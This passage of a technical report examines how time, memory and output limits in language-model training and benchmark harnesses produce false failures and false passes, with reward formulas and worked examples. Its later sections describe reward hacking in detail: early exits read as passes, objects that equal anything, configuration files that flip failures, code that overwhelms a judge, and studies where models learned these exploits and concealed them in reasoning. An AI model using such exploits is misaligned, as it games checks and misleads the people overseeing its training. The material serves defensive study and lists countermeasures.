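Experience from training supports this concern. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model in 147 environments and auditing the rollouts every one to three days. Failures that ended whole sessions, including memory kills, led to fixes in 49 environment repositories. The paper argues that a false zero does more harm than a lost session, because a trainer can retry or drop a lost session, while the model learns from a false zero as if it were a real result. Such zeros also depend on what the model did, so they bias training rather than just adding noise. The evidence for this is operating experience, not a controlled comparison.

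*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents that run arbitrary code under memory caps, separates failures by cause. It scores failures caused by the agent as zero and removes those caused by the server before computing the group's average. Memory failures do not always fit this division. In the `bn-fit-modify` case, the installation failed because of both the agent's decision to install the libraries and the memory limit the operator had set.

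### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset its limits

For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more time, processor capacity and memory than needed, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now gives the agent eight hours, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reach. For version 2.0, Anthropic had suggested a ceiling of three times the recommended amounts, which still constrains resources but removes most of the spurious kills.

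Time limits had distorted earlier results as well. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. On version 2.1, running the same OpenAI model through a different agent program lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, so the slower combination had scored lower because it ran out of time rather than because it was less capable.

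A limit that one model never reaches can still affect another. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on version 4.0, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time, and it also exceeded its maximum output length. Now that the limits on time and memory have been relaxed, most of the remaining errors across all models are refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length.

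### Answers that stop before the end

Trainers cap the length of answers because long ones slow down every step and take up memory on the training machines. In *iCoder-27B* (2026), the longest rollouts caused an out-of-memory failure during the model update. When an answer reaches the cap, generation stops, and a sound solution fails because the final number, the last line of the proof or the end of the program is missing.

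Truncation can affect a large share of answers. In *PAEC* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of them at the start of training, but that share then fell quickly. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered the share of truncated answers from 22.55% to 6.54% at a cap of about 32,000 tokens, and the average answer shrank from 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Accuracy also improved, so much of the lost length was probably unnecessary. However, the share also falls when a model gives up methods that need a long answer, so a drop is not always an improvement.

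Output caps affect hard problems most. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how models use retrieved examples, raised its cap repeatedly, and the share of cut-off answers fell from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. It concludes that this share depends at least as much on difficulty as on the cap. In a pilot, the cap cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model received extra context but only 38.6% when it did not, which made the comparison between the two conditions worthless.

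An output cap occasionally gets a wrong answer accepted. GlyphBench gives credit for a cut-off answer if its grader can extract a correct result from the text. A model might guess the right number, start to argue against it, and reach the cap before settling on another. With Lean, the output could be cut off after a helper lemma but before the main theorem. The text before the cut is valid Lean, so a harness that checks only for errors, and not whether the theorem is present, would accept it.

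### A result line beyond the cut

The harness may also truncate a program's output. Suppose it runs 120 tests on a model's code change and keeps the first 10,000 characters of the log. Each test prints a 60-character result line, and a final line gives the totals. The log is a little over 7,200 characters long, so it fits.

Another version of the change is equally correct but prints a 30-character debugging message before each result. Each test now takes up 90 characters, and the log reaches 10,800 before the final line. The kept part ends ten characters into the entry for test 112, so the last nine results and the totals are lost.

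A third version prints the same debugging messages but fails test 115. Its first 10,000 characters are identical to those of the correct version, so no parser that reads only this text can tell the two apart:

| What the parser requires | Correct change | Change that fails test 115 |
|---|---|---|
| A final line with no failures | Fails | Fails |
| A pass for every expected test | Fails | Fails |
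| No line that reports a failure | Passes | Passes |

Either of the stricter rules discourages debugging messages, which have nothing to do with correctness. The lenient rule rewards any change that prints enough text to push its failures past the cutoff. Keeping the last 10,000 characters would preserve the totals but lose the first nine results, so a parser that requires a passing result for every test would still reject the correct change.

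Truncation can also change the recorded result of a test that runs more than once. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of software-repair tasks, uses a language model to write the log parsers, with instructions to use the last outcome when a test appears more than once. If the log is cut off between two runs of a test, the parser records the earlier outcome, so a test that failed and then passed counts as a failure, and one that passed and then failed counts as a pass.

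A parser can produce the same false zero from a complete log. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a task on the search library Apache Lucene in which the parser was written for a different build tool's output format. It found no results it could read and reported zero, although a separate structured results file showed that all 108 tests had passed. In the audits by Zarov and colleagues, 23 environment repositories needed fixes because the checks had blocked honest work or because the grader or an output cap had hidden results.

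Truncation poses a similar danger when a harness compares a program's output with an expected answer. If a task requires a million lines of seven characters each and the harness keeps only the first megabyte, it will reject every correct program if it compares that megabyte with the whole answer, and accept any program whose first mistake comes later if it checks only the part it kept.

### Text shortened for a judge model

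When a language model grades answers, the harness may shorten the model's input to save money or to fit its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when the whole prompt fit, often by a wide margin for models with short windows.

Truncating the text a judge reads can make it reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, unintentionally limited its judge to 300 characters of each reference answer and 500 of each model's answer. Rejudging 449 affected answers with the full text changed 52 verdicts, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect. A correct answer can fail if its conclusion comes after the cut. A wrong one can pass if it begins with sound calculations and goes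 wrong after the cut, or if the cut removes a condition from the reference answer.

Judges do not reliably penalise missing text. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol gave 35 cut-off answers an average of 0.807 for completeness, compared with 0.781 for 365 whole ones. Granite-4.2-30B rated the two groups almost equally for correctness. All the cut-off answers came from one model, so other differences may have affected the scores. By contrast, judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred the whole answer over a shortened copy shown beside it in 88% to 100% of cases. A missing ending is presumably easier to detect with the whole answer for comparison, which a judge that scores each rollout separately does not have.

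*AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that can inspect an agent's environment, marks shortened text with a visible warning not to assume anything about the missing part, and lets the judge look up the rest. The judge's own reasoning can also be cut off. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, one judge reached its token cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, yet the parser found a verdict in them. The study discarded the whole set because a verdict midway through the reasoning may not be the final one. A model could also learn to overload a judge on purpose, as the next section discusses.

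### DAPO's test of penalties for long answers

ByteDance and Tsinghua University released the training system *DAPO* in March 2025 and used it to train a 32B model on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1. By default, an answer cut off at the length cap also received a penalty. The paper argues that this confuses the model, because it penalizes sound reasoning merely for being long.

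The team first tried overlong filtering, which removes cut-off answers from the update. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. Changing how far each update could raise a token's probability increased accuracy to 38%, and adding a soft length penalty then increased it to 41%.

The soft penalty for an answer of length |y| is

R_length = 0 if |y| ≤ 16,384

R_length = (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096 if 16,384 < |y| ≤ 20,480

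and 20,480 tokens is the cap. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that ends exactly at the cap gets 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty favours shorter answers without ranking a long correct answer below a short wrong one.

The ablation added each technique on top of the previous ones, so the gains of six and three points depend on the order in which they were added. The experiment covered only mathematics. *VL Norm* (2025) later tested both techniques on a number puzzle with a 3B model and found neither effective. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because answers over the cap were no longer penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest answers, which limited exploration and performance.

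### Cut-off answers in the training reports of 2026

Some trainers still penalise every cut-off answer. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives each one a fixed reward of −0.5 because a rubric cannot reliably grade incomplete work. A finished answer gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if it contains no reasoning. A finished answer that has no reasoning and scores zero on the rubric therefore gets −0.6, which is less than the model would have received for running out of tokens.

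Many others filter, but they differ in whether a cut-off answer still counts towards the average that the other answers are compared with. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show why this matters. Let P be the probability that an answer finishes within the cap and q the average reward of finished answers. If cut-off answers earn zero, the overall reward is Pq. Write ∇ for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and b for the average that rewards are compared with. Training only on finished answers then moves the weights along

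∇(Pq) − b∇P

If b also leaves out the cut-off answers, it equals q, and if it counts them as zeros, it equals Pq. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this gives:

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Direction of the update |
|---|---|
| Score zero and train on them | P∇q + q∇P |
| Filter, but count them in the average | P∇q + q(1 − P)∇P |
| Filter and leave them out of the average | P∇q |

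The last row gives the model no incentive to finish. Under it, a model that finishes 10% of its answers and gets 80% of those right would score higher than one that finishes 90% and gets 60% right, although the first solves 8% of problems and the second 54%. In the middle row, the incentive is weak when most answers finish and grows as more reach the cap.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with PPO on coding problems, using a 9B model and a cap of 32,768 tokens. With cut-off answers left in, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When they excluded those answers from both the policy update and the training of PPO's reward-predicting network, the reward of finished answers rose, but nearly all answers eventually hit the cap. Excluding them from only the policy update worked best, though cut-off answers still surged near step 160. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) and *ScienceIDE* (2026) apply the equivalent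 rule in group-based training by counting cut-off rollouts in the group's average but otherwise leaving them out of the update.

Filtering can also remove too much. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which many useful answers were long and regularly hit the cap. Filtering them left too few answers in each group to compare, and learning stalled. Verma responded by raising the cap. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) filters out only some cut-off answers, and none that are incorrect or end in repeated text. Performance rose quickly and then declined when every cut-off answer was filtered, but it was more stable and ended higher under the selective rule.

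Other trainers intervene before the cap or grade what the model has finished. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, added small penalties for overlong responses, cut-off turns or excessive persistence in three of five training runs. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives zero reward to an office task that exceeds its budget, because the overrun may come from repeated or invalid tool calls. For coding and terminal tasks, the harness tests whatever state the agent has left behind and multiplies the reward by 0.8. It can do this because an agent may have repaired the software without ending its session, whereas a mathematics answer cut off before its result has nothing to check.

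In a group with two correct but over-budget rollouts and six wrong ones, the correct rollouts each get a reward of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average of the other seven rewards from each reward and do not divide by the standard deviation. The correct rollouts therefore have an advantage of 0.8 − 0.8/7 = +0.69, and the wrong ones −0.23. If all eight rollouts are correct and two exceed the budget, those two have an advantage of −0.17 and the others +0.06, so the model has only a mild incentive to finish sooner.

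## Early exits and crashes that earn reward

Limits on time, memory and text mostly cause correct answers to lose reward, but a harness can also reward an answer that solves nothing. It may score a quick failure above a slow attempt, treat a program that stopped early as having passed, or accept an answer that its checker could not handle.

### When a quick failure pays more than a slow attempt

If all failures earn the same, a model loses nothing by attempting a hard problem. Some early systems graded failures instead. *CodeRL* (2022) used this scale:

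| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but crashes when run | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

The scale has no entry for timeouts. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adopted the scale and counted a timeout as an error, so a program that runs out of time gets −0.6, while one that finishes with a wrong answer gets −0.3.

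Suppose that an honest attempt at a problem passes with probability p, times out with probability t and otherwise finishes with a wrong answer. Its expected score is

p − 0.6t − 0.3(1 − p − t) = −0.3 + 1.3p − 0.3t

A program that prints "0" and stops is wrong, but it finishes, so it scores −0.3, while a timeout scores −0.6 and a pass scores 1. If honest attempts pass with probability p and time out with probability t, they score more on average than giving up only when 1.3p is larger than 0.3t, which means at least one pass for every 4.3 timeouts. Attempts that pass 10% of the time, time out 60% of the time and give a wrong answer 30% of the time score −0.35 on average, so the model does better by giving up at once, even if every timed-out program is correct. If timeouts also scored −0.3, honest attempts would never score less on average than giving up.

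Training can then reinforce the quick failure. *CodeRL* subtracts the score of a baseline program, which the model writes by always picking the most likely next token. Liu and colleagues also subtract a baseline score. If the baseline program times out, it scores −0.6, while the program that prints "0" scores −0.3. The difference is +0.3, so the update makes printing "0" more likely. For most errors, Liu and colleagues also penalize the line responsible, but a timeout has no such line, so they penalize the whole program.

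Partial credit can have the same effect. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. These stages are meant to discourage programs that crash or print nothing, but a program can earn 0.6 by printing a single character and exiting. If a harness with this scale gave timed-out programs only the 0.2 for valid syntax, an attempt that either passes every test or times out would have to pass half the time to earn as much on average.

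The simpler scale in *SimHack* (2026) does not have this problem. A program gets 0.5 if it compiles and 3 more if it passes. Compiling does not depend on run time, so a slow program keeps its 0.5 and one that fails quickly scores no higher.

These calculations give the direction of the incentive but not how much it will change a model's behavior. But with GRPO, even a small difference in reward between failures matters when no rollout in a group passes, as with the 0.02 timeout penalty in the first section.

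### A clean exit read as a pass

When a program ends, the operating system records a number called the exit status. By convention, zero means that nothing went wrong, so test tools return zero when every test passes. A harness can then read the verdict from that one number.

The test tool's exit status is reliable only if the tool runs to the end. Pytest, a widely used Python test tool, runs the submitted code inside its own process, so the code can end that process and the tests with it. If the code exits with status zero before any test has failed, the harness receives the same status as after a complete run with no failures.

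An early exit, like a timeout, leaves the harness without a test result, but in this case the harness records a pass instead of a failure. Resource limits don't prevent this, because a program that exits immediately uses almost no time or memory.

The same mistake can occur in any check that looks for warnings or errors instead of results. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe a benchmark task that involves upgrading a web application to newer versions of its framework. One check looked for warnings about outdated functions, and an answer could pass by switching the warnings off. They found this while attacking their own verifiers. The corrected check captures the warnings inside the running program.

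### Training with the opening left in place

Several teams have deliberately left such openings in a harness to see what models learn. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) replicated a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to exploit flawed coding environments later sabotaged safety research in other tests. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests contained deliberately wrong expected results, so correct programs failed. The model could earn the reward only by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected results, and the system prompt hinted at both.

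Training lasted 24 steps, with four problems in each. In the runs that learned to exploit the tests, the share of answers using either exploit reached about 100%. Misalignment scores also rose in these runs, but not in runs that never learned the exploits. The misalignment tests included opportunities to commit blackmail and to frame a colleague. Because honest answers could not pass and the prompt described the exploits, the experiment shows how quickly a model adopts an exploit it knows about, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would find one unaided.

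In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 difficult contest problems, for 500 GRPO steps each. They did not alter the tests to make them wrong, but their pytest harness could be exploited in three ways. A program could exit early, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that turns failed results into passes.

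A second, stricter harness checked the same programs without affecting the reward. Hu and colleagues counted a program as an exploit only if it contained one of the three devices, passed the flawed harness and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 programs that met this definition and confirmed that all were exploits.

In one set of runs, the system prompt described the exploits. The pass rate rose on the flawed harness but stayed near zero on the strict one, so almost every pass was an exploit, usually an early exit. This happened with all four models and all five versions of the prompt, which ranged from asking for exploits to forbidding them. Forbidding exploits only delayed them and made them somewhat less common.

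In another set of runs, the prompt did not mention exploits, but the models had trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment at an earlier stage. All four still learned to exploit the harness. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, and Gemma usually wrote a program that did nothing else. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly used the configuration file, while the 7B version started using early exits later and used them less often.

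Reading the models' reasoning would not have reliably exposed these exploits. In the runs without hints, Gemma's and Llama's reasoning left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate in nearly every case. The two Qwen models' reasoning did so in about 30% of cases.

An exploit can also spread to models that never trained on the flawed harness. Hu and colleagues gave other models five passing programs that the trained Gemma model had written for different problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro then produced a confirmed exploit in 28.0% of its programs, Claude-Opus-4.7 in 15.2%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. A trainer who reuses passing programs as examples may therefore spread the exploit.

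### Overloading the checker

A checker can itself run out of time or memory. Suppose a harness collects the failures that the checker reports and gives the reward if the list is empty at the end. An answer that crashes the checker before it reports any failures will pass, because the list is still empty. This rule avoids penalizing the model for the checker's own faults, but it also rewards the model for crashing the checker.

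In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, in which programs are bred by mutation and selection. One old example is a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, where an evolved player placed pieces extremely far from the rest of the game. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed. The rules treated a crash as a forfeit, so the evolved player won and selection favoured the distant moves.

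*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a related case from training a language model. Gaia2 is a Meta benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with the actions in a reference solution. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, the verifier uses a judge model to check whether the agent's wording is equivalent to the reference.

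When the team used this verifier as the reward, the agent learned to exploit the search tasks. These require only one action of this kind, a final message with the answer, so the reward depends heavily on how the judge rates that message. The agent learned to fill it with increasingly complex code. In the published example, the agent has to find the contact who appears in the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message that announces the result, then continues with a long series of nested conditions and never names anyone.

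The code overwhelmed the judge, which then returned the wrong verdict. The effect on training is the same as if the judge had crashed and the harness had defaulted to a pass. Froger and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a judge check, identical for every task, on the style of the message. The check stopped this exploit and prevented reward hacking in later experiments.

Tests on ordinary answers can miss such a weakness. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the Gaia2 verifier accepted were correct. But the runs came from various models working on the benchmark, whereas training pushes a model towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The team also tested the verifier on altered reference solutions, but notes that this catches only behaviour the team anticipated.

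### Why rare exploits spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide the answers a verifier accepts into correct answers and hacks. If the model gives a correct answer with probability p_G and a hack with probability p_H, its average reward is

J = p_G + p_H

Training raises this sum, whichever part grows. The hacked share of accepted answers is q = p_H / (p_G + p_H).

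When the model cannot solve a problem, its average reward equals the probability of an exploit. Training can then reinforce only the exploit, however rare it is. An exploit with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each rollout has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in a training step with 1,024 rollouts. If it is the only rollout in its group to earn reward, the update also weights it heavily.

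A general exploit such as an early exit works on every problem, whereas a correct solution is useful only for similar problems. Updates from unrelated problems therefore reinforce the same few lines of code.

Under the KL objective from the first section, an exploit that starts at 0.1% on a problem with no other rewarded answer rises to only 0.7% at the optimum if β is 0.5, but to 96% if β is 0.1. Hu and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their runs without hints and used no KL penalty in the runs with hints, so the penalty did little to hold exploits back.

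If the model can sometimes solve the problem, the outcome is less certain. Moya and colleagues model training as a continuous process that follows the exact gradient of the reward. With p = p_G + p_H, the rate of change of correct answers is

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

The first term is the gain in correct answers as the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the loss as accepted answers shift towards hacks. When the loss is larger than the gain, reward rises while correctness falls.

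They also derive when the hacked share grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change in the model's weights most increases the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Then q rises if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over hacks. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, so hacks can reinforce their own growth once they are common enough.

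In a simulation, correctness and reward both improved when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers. When hacks started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they started at 50%, it fell throughout. A rare exploit does not always take over when the model also has correct answers to learn from.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The team had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks, so the result shows how an already common exploit can take over, but doesn't show how a rare one becomes common.

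Their analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. A time limit breaks that assumption by rejecting slow correct answers, which raises the share of rewarded answers that are exploits. Suppose a model gives a fast correct answer 2% of the time, a slow correct answer 18% of the time and an early exit 1% of the time. Without a limit, the exit makes up 1/21 of rewarded answers, or about 5%. With a limit that stops the slow answers, it makes up a third, even though the model exits early no more often than before. The limit therefore moves q in the dangerous direction, although the simulated thresholds may not apply to real models.

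A trainer can look for exploits before training starts. *SimHack* samples 1,024 answers per problem in one group of tasks and 256 in another, then estimates how often the untrained model solves each problem and how often it exploits the verifier. With 256 samples, an exploit that occurs once in a thousand answers has only a 23% chance of appearing. A sample with no exploits therefore doesn't rule them out, especially since training can reinforce an exploit that appears on only one of many problems.

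### Defences against false passes

A harness should give reward only when it has a result for every test it was supposed to run. The strict harness that Hu and colleagues used for auditing works this way. It calls the submitted function on each test input in an isolated process, without using pytest, and compares the returned value with the expected one as text. A program that exits early returns no value, so it fails.

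Requiring complete results is not enough if the submitted code can write them itself, so Zeng and colleagues grade a copy of the agent's work in a separate container. Their verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a user account that cannot write the reward or read the expected outputs. It then ends all the agent's processes before computing the score. The team developed these measures by attacking early versions of the verifiers, so its examples show possible exploits rather than ones that models learned in training.

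| False pass | Defence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The program exits before its tests run | Require a returned value for every test | Hu and colleagues |
| The program returns an object that equals anything | Compare the values as text | Hu and colleagues |
| A configuration file changes failures to passes | Run the tests without loading that file | Hu and colleagues |
| A background process overwrites the score | Send the score through a channel the agent cannot write to | Zeng and colleagues |
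| A planted test runner reports every test as passed | Make the harness load its own runner first | Zeng and colleagues |
| The program reads the expected outputs from disk | Deny the program permission to read them | Zeng and colleagues |
| Complex code in a message overwhelms the judge | Add a separate check of the message's style | Froger and colleagues |

A program can still pass a strict harness with hardcoded answers. Hu and colleagues found that hardcoding accounted for most of the Qwen models' strict passes in the runs without hints. Hidden inputs make hardcoding harder. When the harness measures speed, changing the inputs on every run also helps, because it stops a program from reusing stored outputs. In one attack by Zeng and colleagues, reusing outputs made an encryption function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Their verifier now changes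 the inputs slightly on every timed call.

Trainers also need to find exploits they did not anticipate. Moya and colleagues prove that trainers cannot generally find them from the record of prompts, answers and rewards, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding them requires labels from outside the verifier. In the digit task, the team used such labels to correct the updates, and correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The theory behind the correction assumes accurate labels, so labels from a second harness with the same weakness would not help.

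Another language model can review the code, but it should not see the result it is checking. In tests by Hu and colleagues, reviewers blocked most exploits, but most reviewers accepted more of them when told the program had passed. Even the reviewers that accepted almost no exploits rejected some genuine solutions.

Requiring complete results can also create false negatives. If the checker crashes because of its own fault, a correct answer has no results and cannot pass. The harness should record no verdict in these cases.

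## Setting limits and handling answers that exceed them

No single time limit suits every problem, so many harnesses run a reference solution (one known to be correct) and base the limit on its run time.

### Limits scaled to reference solutions

The May 2026 study *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* uses the formula

limit = clamp(3 × t_ref, 10 s, 30 s)

where t_ref is the reference solution's run time. The clamp raises any result below 10 seconds to 10 and lowers any result above 30 seconds to 30. For a reference that takes 2 seconds, tripling gives 6, so the limit is 10 seconds. A 5-second reference gives 15 seconds. A 12-second reference would give 36, so the limit is 30. Problems without a reference get 10 seconds.

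The formula gives some problems more slack than others. A program may take five times as long as the 2-second reference and three times as long as the 5-second one, but only 2.5 times as long as the 12-second one. The upper bound therefore leaves the least slack on problems that need the most computation, and a reference that takes more than 30 seconds would exceed its own limit.

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a benchmark of code generation in five programming languages, times all the reference solutions to a problem, takes the slowest one on its longest-running test and allows three times as long, with no upper bound. Each language has its own limit, adapted to the hardware that runs the tests. In Python and C++, every problem has between 3 and 250 references, so a limit based on the slowest is likely to allow more methods than one based on a single reference. One badly written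 reference can also make the limit very loose, but this matters little here because the limit only has to stop endless loops and extremely slow programs. According to the paper, stricter limits may not be feasible when evaluators lack full control of the hardware.

A trainer can also keep the limit and change the tests. *Klear-CodeTest* runs every generated input through two reference solutions under the problem's time and memory limits. It keeps the input only if both solutions finish and produce the same output. Otherwise, it returns the error to the language model that wrote the input generator, which has up to three rounds to repair the generator. This keeps correct programs from failing because of inputs that even the reference solutions cannot handle.

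*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* uses a softer rule whose threshold depends on the test's purpose. It drops a correctness test if more than 20% of the known correct solutions time out on it. For a speed test the limit is 90%, because a test that most correct programs time out on still separates the fast ones from the rest. The filter can remove at most a quarter of a problem's generated tests for timeouts, so a few odd solutions cannot eliminate all the tests.

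### Where a reference misleads

A reference solution shows how long one method takes, but other valid methods may take far longer, especially in formal proofs. In the problem about two numbers with greatest common divisor 8, described earlier, Lean checks the original proof in 4.87 seconds and the shortened one in 74.63. A limit of three times the original's time, or 14.6 seconds, would reject the shortened proof even though it is valid. If the shortened proof were the reference, the limit would be almost four minutes.

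Contest programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a reference solution uses a formula and finishes in 0.1 seconds, while another correct program builds a table and takes 0.5 seconds. A limit of three times the reference's runtime would reject the second program, even if the contest allowed two seconds. The 10-second minimum in the clamp formula prevents this, so the minimum is more useful than the multiplier on problems with quick references.

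A reference solution in a faster language distorts the time limit more predictably. If a C++ reference takes 0.4 seconds and the same algorithm in Python takes 40 times as long, the Python program needs 16 seconds and fails a 10-second limit. Separate limits for each language solve this only where a reference exists in that language, and some of the PROBE problems have none in Java, C or Rust.

Trainers can catch many of these errors by running known correct answers through the harness they will use for training. The sandbox alone can change the result. *Klear-CodeTest* ran Python solutions to 8,234 contest problems in Firejail, a common sandbox, and in one its team had built. Firejail passed 6,851 of them, and the new sandbox passed 7,058, or 207 more. The paper does not report how much of the difference came from timeouts, but it describes slow execution and compilation failures as weaknesses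 of existing sandboxes.

### When machine load decides the outcome

A program's measured run time is the time it needs on an idle machine multiplied by a slowdown that depends on what else is running, so some programs pass a fixed limit only by luck. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds, and a program runs at full speed in 50% of runs, takes 1.5 times as long in 30%, and takes 2.5 times as long in the other 20%.

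| Time on an idle machine | Chance of finishing within 10 s |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 100% |
| 6 s | 80% |
| 8 s | 50% |
| 12 s | 0% |

The first three programs would earn the same reward on an idle machine, but under this load the reward favours faster programs, even among those that run well within the nominal limit.

Load can also give equally good answers different rewards. Suppose eight correct programs each need 6 seconds, and each has an independent 20% chance of being slowed enough to time out. The chance that at least one times out is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. When exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The update then discourages whatever distinguishes that program from the other seven, even though it failed only because of load. Such errors average out over many updates, but they make each update less informative.

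The developer ganler reports this problem in *Code-R1*, an open-source project for training coding models. Running many checks at once caused timeouts, and programs also failed because they hit operating system limits. In the project's notes, ganler calls the resulting errors false positives, but this report calls them false negatives because working programs lose their reward. ganler recommends testing both the data and the sandbox before every new training set-up.

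*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* measured how unreliable timing can be when tests compete with the language model for resources. The team repeatedly ran unchanged programs on the machines that were also handling training, and ranked each program's speed against a fixed set of human solutions. The rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, so a program could look faster than 30% of human solutions in one run and faster than 70% in another.

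This figure is for rankings of programs that often finish in a fraction of a second, so small delays matter a great deal. A 10-second limit on the same programs is much less sensitive to such delays, as the earlier comparison of two environments showed. Timing noise is most harmful when the reward depends on speed or when many correct answers only just meet the limit.

### Making the measurement steadier

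The Meta team first tried to convert its local test times into the times a separate cluster would have measured. Using 36,660 pairs of measurements, it fitted a formula that predicted worse than guessing the average, because noise in the local times had destroyed information that no later correction could recover. The team then moved its tests to the cluster, which isolates each execution.

Isolation did not remove all variation, because the speed of the whole cluster varied over time. The rank correlation between stored and fresh times was only 0.54, where 1 means an identical order. Rescaling and shifting the times raised it to 0.96. The team also discards rollouts more than 30 training steps old, partly because their times were measured when the cluster was in a different state. Discarding them improved scores by about 5%.

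Separate machines cost money, and strong isolation can be slow. According to ganler, running each program in a Docker container was generally reliable but handled only about 20 samples per second on 192 processor cores. At that rate, 1,024 rollouts take 51 seconds. The project chose Firejail because it was faster.

Repeating a check is simpler. In the example above, a program that needs 6 seconds times out in 20% of runs. If the harness retries after a timeout, the chance that both runs time out is 4%, provided that the load has changed in the meantime. If the machine stays busy for several minutes, the second attempt is likely to fail as well. Retrying also means that every endless loop runs for two full time limits instead of one. If speed is part of the task, accepting the better of two runs makes the effective limit slightly more lenient than the stated one. Milikic and colleagues allowed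 a second attempt after a timeout when they compared the speed of two Lean checking systems.

A harness can limit the number of processor instructions or solver steps instead of time, as Lean does with heartbeats. These counts hardly depend on how busy the machine is, but they don't correspond exactly to time. An instruction that fetches data from main memory can take far longer than one that adds two numbers, so two programs with equal counts may have very different run times. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* gives this mismatch as a reason not to base a speed reward on instruction counts. The mismatch matters less for a limit that only has to contain compute use, though the harness still needs a generous time limit as a backstop.

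The easiest protection is a wider margin between a program's usual running time and the limit. With a limit of 30 seconds instead of 10, all the programs in the table would pass under every level of load. Memory limits need headroom for the same reason, as the Terminal-Bench experiments showed.

### What to do with an unfinished check

Even a well-chosen limit leaves some checks without a verdict. Suppose that two of eight rollouts finish and are correct, two finish and are wrong, and four run out of time. Of those four, two are correct and two are wrong, but the harness does not know which. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

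| Treatment of the unfinished checks | Finished, correct | Finished, wrong | Unfinished, correct | Unfinished, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Exclude them from the update and the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update | no update |
| Run them again until all finish | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Predict the verdicts, with one wrong answer accepted | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 and −1.29 |

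Giving zero to answers that exceed the limits has the drawback described in the first section, but it is the safest choice against abuse because it discourages answers that merely stall the checker.

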